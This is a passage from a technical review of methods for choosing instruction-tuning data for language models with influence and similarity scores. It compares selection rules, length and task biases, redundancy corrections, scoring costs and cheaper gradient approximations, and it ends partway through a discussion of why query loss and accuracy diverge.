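$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\,\pi_{ji} - \varepsilon H(\pi) + \tau_1 \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \mu) + \tau_2 \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, \nu)$$

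Here $\pi_{ji}$ is the mass moved from query $j$ to candidate $i$, and $C_{ji}$ is the distance between them. The entropy term $H$ spreads the mass out. The KL terms measure how far the totals sent by the queries ($r$) and received by the candidates ($c$) differ from the prescribed shares $\mu$ and $\nu$. The rule selects the candidates that receive the most mass.

Nayak and colleagues set $\tau_1$ to infinity, $\tau_2$ to 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. Every query must then send out its full share, but the penalty on the candidates' totals is so weak that the solution is close to a simple formula:

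$$c_i \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-C_{ji}/\varepsilon)}{\sum_k \exp(-C_{jk}/\varepsilon)}$$

Each of the $M$ queries distributes its share of the mass by a softmax over similarity, so this is a soft version of the nearest-neighbor rule. In the example, nearly all the mass goes to A and C.

### Which rule works best

Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS scores fixed and changed only the selection rule. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, drawn from the instruction collection Tulu V2, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B three times for each setting. The target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, the programming test Codex, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

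Round-robin tended to give the best accuracy at small budgets, while UOT and KNN-KDE did better at larger ones. The maximum rule did poorly on three of the five tasks and often had the highest query loss at large budgets. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it picks examples close to only some of the queries, as it does in the table above. Their version of the rule takes the maximum over individual queries, whereas the original LESS first averages within each subtask.

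Round-robin may lose its advantage at larger budgets because it takes the same number of examples for every query, even after the good matches for a query have run out. With GSM8K's eight queries, that means about 63 examples per query at a budget of 500, but 1,250 at a budget of 10,000. UOT can select more examples for some queries than for others.

Some of these patterns also appeared with newer models. Round-robin did best on BBH with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and UOT often did best on MMLU-Pro at high budgets with Olmo 3 7B. Selecting data for all five tasks at once gave results similar to those from selecting for each task separately, though Nayak and colleagues tested this only with Llama 3.2 3B.

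The patterns did not hold when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection with more mathematics, code and precise instructions. No rule was consistently best across tasks, budgets and models, and random selection was competitive at higher budgets. The advice to start with round-robin and switch to transport for larger budgets therefore rests mainly on results from Tulu V2. A developer with another pool would have to test the rules on that pool.

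### What the rules have in common

Nayak and colleagues interpret all these rules as ways of bringing the subset close to the query set. They support this with an upper bound on the test loss:

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \text{other terms}$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between sets of examples, $T$ is the test set, and $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the training loss on the subset. A subset closer to the queries lowers the first term, but the bound may still be large if the queries don't represent the test set or if the subset is noisy and hard to fit.

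The theorem assumes a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual language-model loss does not, so the theorem is better as an intuition than as a guarantee. Distance also doesn't account for repetition. A subset of many copies of each query's nearest neighbor could be very close to the query set and still teach the model little.

### Length bias

Short responses tend to have large gradients, so inner-product scores favor them. If the token gradients were independent and had equal norms, the norm of their average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 400-token response would have half the gradient norm of a 100-token response. Xia and colleagues found that the norm of the Adam update also falls rapidly as responses get longer. A model trained only on short responses may not learn to write long ones.

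Cosine similarity removes the effect of the norm, but LESS still selects comparatively short examples. Nayak and colleagues found that, at a budget of 10,000, LESS chose shorter examples than RDS+ or a sentence-embedding model on all five tasks, although all three methods used cosine similarity and round-robin.

For GSM8K, Nagaraj and colleagues selected examples that averaged 446 tokens with TRIM, 323 with LESS, and 259 with TAGCOS, which uses gradients from a single checkpoint. These averages do not show which length is best for the task.

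Comparing methods at the same number of examples can be misleading because the examples they select differ in length. A budget of 13,500 examples contains about 6.0 million tokens if TRIM selects them, 4.4 million if LESS does, and 3.5 million if TAGCOS does. TRIM's higher accuracy on GSM8K could therefore come partly from training on more text. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples also help RDS+ and sentence embeddings at larger budgets.

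Setting the budget in tokens would make such comparisons fairer. A developer could also select separately within length ranges, comparing short examples only with other short ones. Xia and colleagues suggest the more fundamental remedy of selecting tokens instead of whole examples, because only some of the gradients within a response are helpful.

### Task imbalance

When a developer selects data for several tasks at once, some tasks may have higher influence scores than others across the whole pool. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, using Llama-3-8B and UltraInteract, a pool of mathematics, code and logic examples. They computed LESS scores for 50 queries from each of seven tasks.

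MMLU had higher average influence than BBH, even though it is less similar to the pool. The LESS rule takes the maximum over tasks, so these higher scores led it to select too many examples for MMLU. The extra examples did not improve accuracy on MMLU, which was 64.7 with a budget of 10%, compared with 64.9 for random selection.

Response length may be part of the cause here too, this time on the query side. Across six of the seven tasks, those with shorter average responses had higher influence (correlation −0.77), but that is only six data points, and the relationship disappears within individual tasks. The seventh, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, did not fit the pattern.

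Dai and colleagues propose a rule called BIDS, which has two steps. It first puts all queries on the same scale. For each query $j$, it subtracts the mean score over the pool and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Suppose one candidate scores 0.05 on an MMLU query, where the mean score is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Another scores 0.02 on a coding query, where the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The MMLU candidate has the higher raw score, but the coding candidate has the higher normalized score, 3 compared with 1.

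BIDS then builds the subset one example at a time. At each step it compares every remaining candidate with the average of the examples already in the subset $S$, and adds the one with the largest improvement on any query:

$$\Delta_i = \max_j \left( \tilde A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \tilde A_{kj} \right)$$

If the scores in the two-query example were already normalized, BIDS would start with A. On query 2, C scores 0.6 higher than A and D scores 0.4 higher, while B scores no higher than A on either query. BIDS would therefore add C next.

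The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks. All rows except random selection use the same influence scores.

| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B, 5% | 10% | 15% | Mistral-7B, 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Sum over queries | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Maximum over tasks (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
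| Maximum over queries | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| Normalized maximum over queries | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

Adding normalization to the maximum over queries improves results by about 0.6 points on average, and step-by-step selection adds another 0.4. BIDS has the highest average in every column, with a tie in one, but the gains are small and come largely from one task, IFEval. With Llama-3-8B and a 10% budget, IFEval accounts for about two thirds of the lead over random selection. At 15%, BIDS gains 3.8 points on IFEval and loses slightly on the other six tasks combined. IFEval is also the noisiest task, which is why Dai and colleagues report the median of three runs for it.

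The same caution applies to their finding that 15% of the data can beat the whole pool. Over four epochs, the BIDS subset averaged 47.1 with Llama-3-8B, against 46.7 for the full pool. The full pool was clearly better on MATH, a test of competition mathematics (32.3 against 26.9), but the BIDS subset made up for this on IFEval. The scoring model had also trained on the entire pool for four epochs, so selection did not save the compute of full training.

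Round-robin avoids the scale problem without normalization because it only compares candidates for the same query. Dai and colleagues did not compare BIDS with round-robin, so it is unclear whether BIDS improves on it. Ivison and colleagues used round-robin with RDS+ to choose 326,000 examples for several tasks at once. Balance also depends on which queries the developer provides. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the average score was 50.9 with the standard query set, but 47.8 when the queries came only from WildChat, a collection of user conversations.

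### Redundancy

Dai and colleagues noticed that as their selection rules improved, the models did better even though the selected examples had lower influence on the highest-scoring tasks. Choosing the highest scores did not work best because similar examples often teach the same thing, so adding up their scores overstates what they contribute together.

A one-parameter case shows the size of the error. Let the query loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2$, with $\theta$ starting at 0, and suppose that each of two identical examples moves $\theta$ by 0.5. The slope at the start is −1, so a first-order estimate predicts that each example will lower the loss by 0.5, or 1.0 in total. But the loss starts at only 0.5, and the first example actually lowers it by 0.375 and the second by 0.125. A different example that lowered the loss by 0.2 through another parameter would be a better second choice.

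Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by including the curvature of the query loss. Let $u_z = H^{-1} g_z$ be the parameter shift from the classical influence function, up to sign and scale, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over the examples selected so far. With $n$ training examples and $H_q$ as the Hessian of the query loss, adding candidate $z$ changes that loss by about

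$$m(z \mid S) = -\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top u_z + \frac{1}{n^2}\, u_S^\top H_q u_z + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_z^\top H_q u_z$$

The term with $g_q$ is the ordinary influence estimate. The term with $u_S$ is a penalty that grows when the candidate would change the query loss in the same way as the examples already selected. The last term depends only on the candidate. At each step, the rule adds the candidate with the lowest total. This correction refines the estimate of how the query loss responds, whereas Basu and colleagues' earlier correction for groups refined the estimate of how the parameters move.

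The penalty does not treat all similar examples as redundant. Heo and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, similar examples overlap if they share a label and complement each other if they don't. Two nearly identical emails, one spam and one legitimate, help a spam filter learn what separates them. A rule that removed examples just because their text was similar might discard one of them.

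In tests on handwritten digits, the top examples by ordinary influence came from only a few of the ten digits when the subset was small, and models trained on them did worse than models trained on random examples. With the interaction term, the subset was about as varied as a random one and gave a lower test loss.

Heo and colleagues then selected 5% of the pool Xia and colleagues had used (13,534 examples) and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks, covering mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA), science and common sense (ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and ECQA), and reading comprehension (SQuAD). The table gives averages over five seeds.

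| Task | Random | Ordinary influence, top k | LESS | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.75 | 19.35 | 41.83 | 52.69 |
| AQuA | 24.65 | 20.63 | 8.82 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.11 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag | 56.46 | 48.66 | 62.11 | 63.43 |
| PIQA | 77.50 | 77.38 | 77.40 | 79.39 |
| ECQA | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.19 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD | 75.76 | 76.92 | 76.73 | 79.87 |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 61.17 | 66.85 |

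The most informative comparison is with ordinary influence, because both methods use the same gradients and differ only in the curvature terms. Those terms raise the average by 9.5 points, although GSM8K alone accounts for half of that. Ordinary influence does worse than random selection, but adding the terms makes it better than random selection on all seven tasks. The extra step takes only about 50 seconds per task once the gradients are available.

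The comparison with LESS is harder to interpret because LESS scores only 8.8% on AQuA. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would give about 20%, and a score this low suggests a problem with how the model gives its answers more than a lack of mathematical ability. Without AQuA, LESS averages 69.9 and random selection 69.4, so LESS no longer looks worse than random. The interaction-aware method still leads with 72.8.

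Heo and colleagues did not test simpler remedies for redundancy, such as KNN-KDE, on the same influence scores. Round-robin alone would not prevent redundancy, because a copy of candidate A in the pool would be the next choice for query 1.

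## What scoring costs, and cheaper ways to estimate influence

Computing the gradients behind the scores can take days, though choosing a subset afterward takes little time. Selection saves compute only if it uses less than the training it avoids.

### Counting forward passes

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass of the scoring model on one candidate. Computing a gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so LESS, which uses four checkpoints, takes the equivalent of about twelve per candidate. TRIM runs a single forward pass per candidate at one checkpoint.

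The warmup adds little compute to either method. Training on 5% of the pool for four epochs takes 0.05 × 4 × 3, or 0.6 forward passes per pool example. Processing the query set takes almost no compute because it has at most a few hundred examples.

Nagaraj and colleagues timed five methods, each using Llama-2-7B to score the same 270,000 examples on one H200, an Nvidia data-center processor. RDS, an older method related to RDS+, compares hidden states at several checkpoints. In the table, RDS is assumed to use four, as LESS does.

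| Method | Forward passes per candidate | Preparation (hours) | Scoring (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 1 | 1.41 | 2.99 | 4.40 |
| TAGCOS | 3 | 1.41 | 12.75 | 14.16 |
| RDS | 4 | 1.41 | 19.07 | 20.48 |
| LESS | 12 | 1.41 | 34.35 | 35.76 |
| S2L | 1 for each point on the loss curve | 27.96 | 59.99 | 87.95 |

Scoring with LESS took 11.5 times as long as with TRIM, close to the predicted factor of 12. RDS took 6.4 times as long as TRIM, compared with a predicted factor of 4, so the number of forward passes predicts running time only roughly.

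S2L, a loss-based method, is the slowest. It has to train on the whole pool to record its loss curves, which took 28 hours, compared with 1.4 hours for the warmup. Even without this training, its other 60 hours would have made it the slowest. At TRIM's speed, 60 hours is enough for about 20 forward passes per candidate, so S2L probably recorded the losses at many points.

The comparison also runs S2L without its main way of saving computation, a small scoring model that can be about a hundredth the size of Llama-2-7B. If running time shrank in proportion, the 88 hours would fall to less than one. Small models use a processor less efficiently, so the true figure would be higher, but S2L is not inherently slow. Simpler loss-based scores need little computation even on a large model, since perplexity takes one forward pass and IFD takes two.

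LESS has a more serious problem, because it took 36 hours to choose 5% of the pool, longer than the 28 hours that S2L's preparation shows for training on the entire pool.

### Charging selection against training time

Two ratios express this comparison. The Selection-to-Tuning Ratio, which was introduced with Data Whisperer, divides the time spent on selection by the time that fine-tuning on the full dataset would take. The Alignment Efficiency Ratio, from the P2D paper by Chen and colleagues, also counts the time spent training on the selected subset:

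$$\mathrm{STR} = \frac{t_{\text{select}}}{t_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \mathrm{AER} = \frac{t_{\text{select}} + t_{\text{subset}}}{t_{\text{full}}}$$

An Alignment Efficiency Ratio above 1 means the developer would have finished sooner by training on the whole pool. If training on 5% of the pool takes 5% of 28 hours, the two ratios calculated from the H200 times are 0.16 and 0.21 for TRIM, and 1.28 and 1.33 for LESS.

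Chen and colleagues measured the Alignment Efficiency Ratio for methods that select 10% of a dataset. In these runs they trained all parameters on the selected examples.

| Selection method | GSM8K | DialogSum | BioInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2D | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Data Whisperer | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| IFD | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Nuggets | 1.91 | 3.28 | 1.62 |

Attention-based scoring can be slow. On DialogSum, Data Whisperer took 12% longer than training on the full dataset and still gave a lower score, 41.5 compared with 46.5. Data Whisperer and P2D make the model generate answers one token at a time, which takes much longer than processing a finished response in one pass.

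These ratios include a surprisingly large amount of training time. When Chen and colleagues trained only a random 10% of the heads on the same selected data, every ratio fell by 0.33. Training all parameters on the subset must therefore have taken at least a third as long as the full run, rather than the roughly one tenth expected from using a tenth of the data. Even random selection, which requires no scoring, would have a ratio of at least 0.33 here.

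The paper's headline 7.0x speedup is for the complete P2D method over Nuggets, the slowest baseline. The speedup over Data Whisperer and ordinary training of all parameters is about 2.9x.

Both ratios count all the compute used for selection against one training run, which overstates the compute per run for methods whose work a developer can reuse. LESS stores compressed gradients for the pool, so selecting data for another task requires gradients only for the new queries. Spread over ten tasks, its 36 hours become 3.6 per task. Schmidt and colleagues similarly advise that compute-heavy selection is worthwhile only when enough training follows to spread out the compute.

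TRIM's forward passes are harder to reuse. A developer who knows all the tasks in advance can score the pool for all of them together, but a task added later needs either a new pass or stored hidden states for every token. For a pool of about 197,000 examples and 86 million tokens, with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, those states would take about 700 gigabytes. The LESS gradients for the same pool would take about 13 gigabytes.

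### When selection paid for itself

Yin and Rush made the cost of scoring part of the selection problem. Instead of limiting the number of examples, they limited the total compute $K$ for scoring and training:

$$\max_{S \subseteq D}\ \mathrm{performance}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

The sum runs over the whole pool because a method has to score an example before it can reject it.

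"Compute-Constrained Data Selection" reports results from more than 600 trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 2 family, tested on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. The selection methods included random selection, perplexity and LESS, along with two that need little compute. BM25 scores text by matching words and can run on a single processor core, and the other compares embeddings from a small model.

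The scoring methods that use little compute usually gave the best performance for a given amount of total compute. Perplexity and gradients often chose better examples, but the improvement seldom made up for the compute used in scoring. According to fitted performance curves, perplexity makes up for it when the model to be trained is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradients do when it is about 10 times as large.

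Simple arithmetic makes these ratios plausible. Computing an example's gradient takes as much compute as one training step on it, so scoring the pool with a model the same size as the one being fine-tuned takes as much as a full epoch of training on the whole pool. A scoring model one-tenth the size takes a tenth of an epoch. Perplexity needs only a forward pass, which is about a third of the compute of a training step, so with a scoring model one-fifth the size it takes about a fifteenth of an epoch.

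The exact ratios deserve less trust than the general pattern. Yin and Rush fitted this curve to their results:

$$P(k) = (\bar P - P_0)\left(1 - \exp\left(-\lambda\, \frac{C(k)}{C(|D|)}\right)\right) + P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is performance before fine-tuning, $\bar P$ is the upper limit, and $C(k)$ is the compute used to score the pool and train on $k$ examples. A larger $\lambda$ means that performance rises faster with compute. The curve assumes that every method reaches the same performance after an epoch on the full pool, which rules out the possibility that training on a subset works better than training on the whole pool. Taken literally, it also predicts that scoring alone improves performance, since $C(k)$ is positive even when $k$ is zero.

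Using a smaller scoring model also assumes that the data it selects will work well for the larger one. Nagaraj and colleagues tested this by using Llama-2-7B to select data for Llama-2-13B. The larger model trained on this data scored 54.5 on MMLU, 49.8 on BBH and 56.7 on TyDiQA, compared with 54.1, 50.0 and 54.1 when it was used to select its own data. This is encouraging, but the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, far short of ten times.

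A later paper, *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025), limits the total number of examples processed in training, counting repeats, and optimizes both the size of the subset and its members. Under this limit, a smaller subset means more repetitions of each example, so the best subset can change with the compute available.

### LESSER: gradients from a forward pass

LESSER, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, needs no backward pass because it uses only the gradient of the output layer. A forward pass provides both factors of this gradient, the output error $p_l - e_{y_l}$ and the final hidden state $h_l$:

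$$g(z) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} (p_l - e_{y_l})\, h_l^\top$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first token is correct, and the hidden state is (2, 1). The error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and multiplying it by the hidden state gives the gradient

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unlike hidden-state similarity, LESSER also accounts for the model's errors. For two single-token responses, the inner product of the gradients is the inner product of the errors times that of the hidden states. Suppose a query has the same hidden state and the same probabilities as the candidate above, but its correct answer is the second token. Its error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the inner product of the two errors is −0.36. The two examples match perfectly by hidden-state similarity, but the inner product of their gradients is negative,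 so training on the candidate would make the query's correct answer less likely.

The output-layer gradient of Llama-2-7B has 131 million entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the error and the hidden state by random matrices, which shortens them to 64 and 128 numbers, before taking their product. The product has 8,192 entries, the same number that LESS stores per checkpoint. The compression adds about 0.01% to the computation of the forward pass.

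LESS needs 9.7 times as much computation as LESSER to score the same pool. The factor is lower than 12 because LESS uses LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights. The backward pass can skip the gradients for those weights, so it takes about as much computation as a forward pass instead of twice as much. Scoring with one LESS checkpoint therefore takes as much computation as about 2.4 forward passes: 2 for the forward and backward passes, and 0.4 for the LoRA gradients and their compression.

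The saving in time was larger. On an A100, an older Nvidia processor, LESSER took 576 seconds to score 10,000 examples, while LESS took 2,563 seconds at a single checkpoint. At those rates, scoring the full pool of 197,196 examples would take LESSER 3.2 hours and LESS, using four checkpoints, 56.2 hours, which makes LESSER 17.8 times faster. These figures exclude the warmup that LESS also needs.

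Even with LESSER, scoring takes more computation than training. When Zhang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples and trained on them for two epochs, scoring accounted for 77% of the combined computation with LESSER and 97% with LESS.

### How accurate LESSER is

Zhang and colleagues compared LESSER with LESS, RDS+ and random selection on five tasks, using four models and budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. All three scoring methods used round-robin selection, and each result is a mean over three training seeds. Across the 60 settings, LESSER's score differed by an average of 1.3 points from that of LESS, 2.2 points from that of RDS+ and 2.6 points from that of random selection.

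These averages ignore which method did better. With the sign included, LESSER scored only 0.2 points lower than LESS on average. LESS did better in 35 settings, LESSER in 20, and they tied in 5. The gap is small largely because LESSER led by an average of 1.6 points on the programming task. On the other four tasks, LESS led by about 0.6.

One unusual result inflates the gap between random selection and the other methods. With OLMo3-7B and 5,000 examples, random selection scored 28.7 on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 12.1 between seeds, while every other method scored above 73. Without that setting, the average difference between LESSER and random selection falls from 2.6 points to 1.9. LESSER's average lead over random selection is then 1.4 points, and LESS's is 1.6.

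Gaps of this size are hard to interpret for individual tasks, because scores changed by up to 3.0 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated random selection with new subsets. LESSER performs close to LESS on average, but the two methods are not interchangeable on every task.

The experiment also can't isolate how much accuracy is lost by using the output-layer gradient, because LESS used four warmup checkpoints and the Adam correction, while LESSER used the pretrained model with neither. Warmup greatly improved LESS, so it might also improve LESSER with little extra compute. The similar accuracy is more surprising because the two methods choose mostly different examples.

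### Smaller models, fewer gradients and no backward pass

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces **Iprox**, which scores data with a compressed version of the target model. Iprox replaces the model's large weight matrices with products of thinner ones, chosen to preserve the influence scores instead of the weights themselves. It then briefly trains the compressed model so that its gradients match those of the original.

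For Llama-3.2-3B, building the proxy and scoring with it took 43 to 51 minutes, while scoring with the full model took 90. Heavy compression reduces accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning on data chosen by the full model gave an average score of 49.1 over three benchmarks, compared with 49.0 for the 2.5-billion-parameter proxy and 47.5 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The smallest proxy offers little advantage over the ready-made Llama-3.2-1B, which gave 47.4 and took about 40 minutes.

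**ClusterUCB** computes full scores for only part of the pool. Wang and colleagues group candidates with similar gradients into 150 clusters, then repeatedly draw and score an example from the cluster with the highest mean score so far plus one standard deviation. A cluster with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06 therefore ranks above one with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, because it is more likely to contain exceptionally high scores.

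With full scores for 20% of the pool, the method averaged 36.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for LESS and 34.6 when the 20% was chosen at random. However, the clustering requires one gradient for every candidate. Adding four gradients for a fifth of the pool brings the total to about 5.4 forward passes per candidate, so the computation falls by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 5. The method also missed 6% to 31% of the true top scorers in a test at one checkpoint, depending on the task.

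**Reusing stale gradients** saves work when a developer scores the pool at several checkpoints. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, combined old candidate gradients with new query gradients. After 40 further training steps, the old gradients still ranked the pool almost correctly (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), but the top 10% of that ranking missed 10% to 22% of the right examples. Recomputing the gradients of the top 30% restored exactly the right subset in all seven settings.

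The first checkpoint still needs gradients for the whole pool, so over four checkpoints each candidate needs an average of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 gradients instead of 4. Each later round of selection was 3.4 times faster.

This did not fully preserve accuracy. Su and colleagues trained on subsets with fixed quotas for each data source and range of prompt lengths, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 55.3 with fresh gradients to 51.0. The recomputed 30% came mostly from the highest-scoring source, so much of the selection from the other source still depended on old scores. Recomputing the top 30% within each group recovered more than 99% of the correct subset for GSM8K, but they did not train a model on that version. Some of the loss may also be training noise, since retraining on the same subset gave a standard deviation of about 4 points.

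**Influence distillation** computes exact scores for a small sample of "landmark" examples and estimates the rest from their similarity to these. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) used 4,096 landmarks. It measured similarity using a vector that takes less computation to produce and describes how the model responds to a small parameter change. Selection was 2.9 to 3.5 times faster than with the more compute-intensive baselines, and average performance was higher for three of the four models. The estimates could be wrong for examples that resemble none of the landmarks.

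**ZOIF**, by He and colleagues, estimates influence from small changes in loss instead of gradients. It first uses forward passes to estimate a curvature-adjusted parameter direction that would raise the query loss. It then moves the parameters slightly in that direction and measures each candidate's loss before and after. If a candidate's loss also rises, training on it should lower both losses, so it gets a favorable score.

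The best of four ZOIF variants averaged 51.97 over three benchmarks with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 51.68 for LESS and 49.70 for random selection. The difference from LESS is within the variation between runs.

ZOIF saves memory but little or no time. With one way of handling the curvature on Llama-2-7B, it reduced peak memory from 34 to 13 gigabytes, because a forward pass does not have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. It took about 44 hours in total, compared with 43 for the equivalent gradient-based method. The times are similar mostly because, with LoRA, a forward and backward pass takes about as long as ZOIF's two forward passes. When He and colleagues scored with all the parameters of a much smaller model, ZOIF reduced the scoring time from 37.6 to 22.5 hours.

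### What remains of the cost advantage of attention

The table gives the estimated compute per candidate in forward passes, counting each gradient as three. It leaves out fixed compute, such as finding AIR's retrieval heads or ZOIF's direction.

| Method | Signal | Scoring | Warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESSER | Output-layer gradient | 1 | None |
| TRIM | Attention and hidden states | 1 | 0.6 |
| AIR | Loss with heads disabled | 2 | None |
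| ZOIF | Loss after a parameter change | 2 | None |
| LESS with ClusterUCB | Gradients | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| LESS with stale gradients | Gradients | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| LESS | Gradients | 12 | 0.6 |

LESSER removes almost all of the speed advantage of attention-based scoring. At the speed of TRIM's forward pass on the H200, it would score 270,000 candidates in about 3 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for TRIM including its warmup. It would also be much faster than methods that have to generate answers, such as Data Whisperer. ClusterUCB and stale gradients narrow the gap but still need more than three times as much compute as TRIM, while Iprox roughly halves the compute needed for gradient scoring. A developer with enough compute for one forward pass per candidate can therefore choose between attention and gradients by how well the resulting models perform.

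## Testing whether a higher score leads to higher accuracy

Comparing a method's top-scoring examples with random ones shows only whether the top of the ranking is useful. If a score measures usefulness, examples from each part of the ranking should train a better model than examples ranked below them. Nayak and colleagues tested this by training on examples from every part of the ranking.

Researchers who study data attribution often use a different check, the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data and test whether the sum of each subset's scores predicts the resulting model's output. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that this metric can't evaluate scores for a specific checkpoint. Selection methods compute their scores at specific checkpoints, so a direct training test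 suits them better.

### How the banded test works

The test has six steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every query and every candidate.
2. Order the whole pool by round-robin selection, continuing until no candidates are left.
3. Cut the ordering into ten equal bands, with the candidates closest to the queries in band 1. A pool of 198,000 examples gives about 19,800 per band.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the top 500 examples of each band. Nayak and colleagues trained for two epochs with a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002.
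5. Measure each model's loss on the query set and its accuracy on the test set.
6. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between band number and loss, and between band number and accuracy.

For ten bands without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i^2}{10\,(10^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a band's number and the rank of its result. A good score should give a correlation near 1 for loss, which should rise with distance from the queries, and near −1 for accuracy, which should fall.

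The correlation describes the whole ranking, but a developer trains only on the top. If the loss rose steadily from band 2 to band 10 but band 1 had the highest loss of all, the correlation would still be 0.45. If only bands 1 and 2 swapped places, it would be 0.99. Band 1 therefore needs to be checked separately. With only ten points, a single correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

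### What gradients predict

Nayak and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B with LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and embeddings from GTR-T5, a separate text-embedding model. The tasks were BBH, Codex, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro.

Only LESS predicted query loss consistently. Its band closest to the queries gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, and the loss rose steadily with distance. For RDS+ and text embeddings, the correlations between distance and loss were weak or inconsistent. The band farthest from the queries had the lowest loss with RDS+ on BBH and with text embeddings on MMLU-Pro.

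LESS also correlated strongly with accuracy on four of the five tasks. But models trained on the closest band by text embeddings were more accurate than those trained on the closest band by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss. Embeddings can therefore place better examples at the top, even though LESS orders the pool as a whole more reliably.

Nayak and colleagues then divided the closest band into ten smaller ones. LESS still predicted query loss within the closest band, but accuracy differed little between the smaller ones. The LESS score can therefore separate useful regions of the pool from useless ones, but small differences in score near the top seem to matter little for accuracy.

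With newer models, LESS scores still correlated strongly with query loss, but their correlation with accuracy weakened in some cases, such as BBH and Codex with SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. For the Dolci Instruct pool, the paper's main text describes the link to accuracy as less consistent, while its appendix reports that distance often correlated strongly with accuracy, most strongly for LESS. The ranking of methods clearly changed. RDS+ and text embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, while LESS remained better on TyDiQA.

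### The repetition with LESSER

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for LESSER, their method based on output-layer gradients. On Llama-2-7B, the mean correlation between band and query loss was 0.86. Across four models and five tasks, the mean correlation was 0.71 for LESSER, 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+. LESSER's average on the three newer models alone works out at about 0.67.

LESSER's correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 model-task pairs, and its closest band had the lowest loss in 18. The only pair without a positive correlation was OLMo3-7B on MMLU-Pro, at −0.03. The closest band still had the lowest loss for that pair, so selecting by score gave a good subset even though the score didn't order the rest of the pool.

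LESSER's advantage over RDS+ probably comes from using the model's output errors, which RDS+ doesn't use. It could also come from the choice of tokens, since LESSER uses only response tokens while RDS+ averages over the whole example. A warmup can't explain the advantage because neither method has one.

Each band had only one training run. The repetition measured query loss but not accuracy, so it confirms that gradients predict loss but adds no evidence about the weaker link to accuracy.

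### Why loss and accuracy come apart

Query loss is an average over every token of a response, but accuracy often depends on only a few of them. Suppose a worked solution has 50 tokens, one of which is the final number. Training lowers the loss on each of the other 49 tokens by 0.1 but lowers the probability of the correct number from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises that token's loss by 0.69. The average loss falls by 0.08, even though the model is now half as likely to give the right number.

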